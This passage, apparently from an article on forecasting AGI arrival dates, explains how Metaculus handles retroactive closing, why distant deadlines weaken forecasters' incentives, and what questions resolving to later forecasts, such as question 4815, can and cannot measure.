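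Metaculus sometimes closes a question retroactively when the event's date is hard to establish. Once the answer is known, it sets the close date to a time before the event. Metaculus permits this only if the timing is unknown and has no effect on the answer. For example, nobody may know when a jury will reach its verdict, but the date doesn't decide whether the defendant wins. The answer to "Will AGI arrive before 2031?" does depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI came in June 2028 and Metaculus rescored everyone as though the question had always been due to close that month, it would bring back the flaw that Sempere and Lawsen describe. Metaculus therefore does not close such questions retroactively, even if their text says it will.

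A proper score can't make people care about a result years away. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster about a question on the forecasting site Foretell. The question concerned American antitrust lawsuits and could probably resolve No only after five years. He expected a lot of points from a Yes, but said of a distant No, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then." An AGI question with a 2050 deadline gives forecasters even less reason to worry about a No.

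### Questions that resolve to a later forecast

Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting what people will believe on a nearer date. Metaculus question 4815, Tamay's *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first …* (2020), asked people to predict which date top forecasters would give for AGI on that day. It opened in July 2020, closed in April 2022 and attracted 81 forecasters. Their median was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. On 1 July 2022 the question resolved to June 2030.

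The top forecasters' date was therefore almost five years earlier than the community's median, and earlier than its lower quartile. According to Metaculus' page for the question, the community still earned a Baseline score of 26.2, where a forecast spread evenly over the range earns zero. The range ran from 2023 to 2110, so a forecast concentrated around the 2030s was much better than an even spread.

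The question measured how well people could predict other forecasters' opinions two years ahead. The result showed that the community had expected the top forecasters' date to be later than it was. It couldn't show whether June 2030 was a good forecast for AGI or May 2035 a bad one. Even if AGI arrives in May 2035, as the 81 forecasters' date implied, their answer to this question will still have been wrong.

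The result also depends on the day chosen for resolution. Barnett's question on Metaculus uses a different definition and is open to everyone. Its median forecast was April 2030 in February 2025 and mid-2033 by that October. A question that resolved to the community's forecast would have given dates about three years apart depending on which of those months was chosen, even though AGI had not arrived by either.

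A forecaster who is asked to predict their own future median for AGI shouldn't simply give their current one, even if they expect no news. Ruth's median is in 2033, but if 2027 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else, it will be in 2034, so she should now predict 2034 as her median at the start of 2028.

There are other reasons to keep the two kinds of forecast apart. A forecaster who expects a wave of hype might predict that the top forecasters will give an early date, while personally expecting a late one. A forecaster in the top group can also influence the answer. And if everyone makes the same mistake about AGI, people will score well by sharing or predicting that mistake.

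In principle, forecasters could link such questions in a chain. In 2027 they would predict what the forecast will be in 2030, in 2030 they would predict the 2033 forecast, and so on until AGI arrives. Each prediction would be scored within three years, but only the last would be scored against the arrival of AGI.
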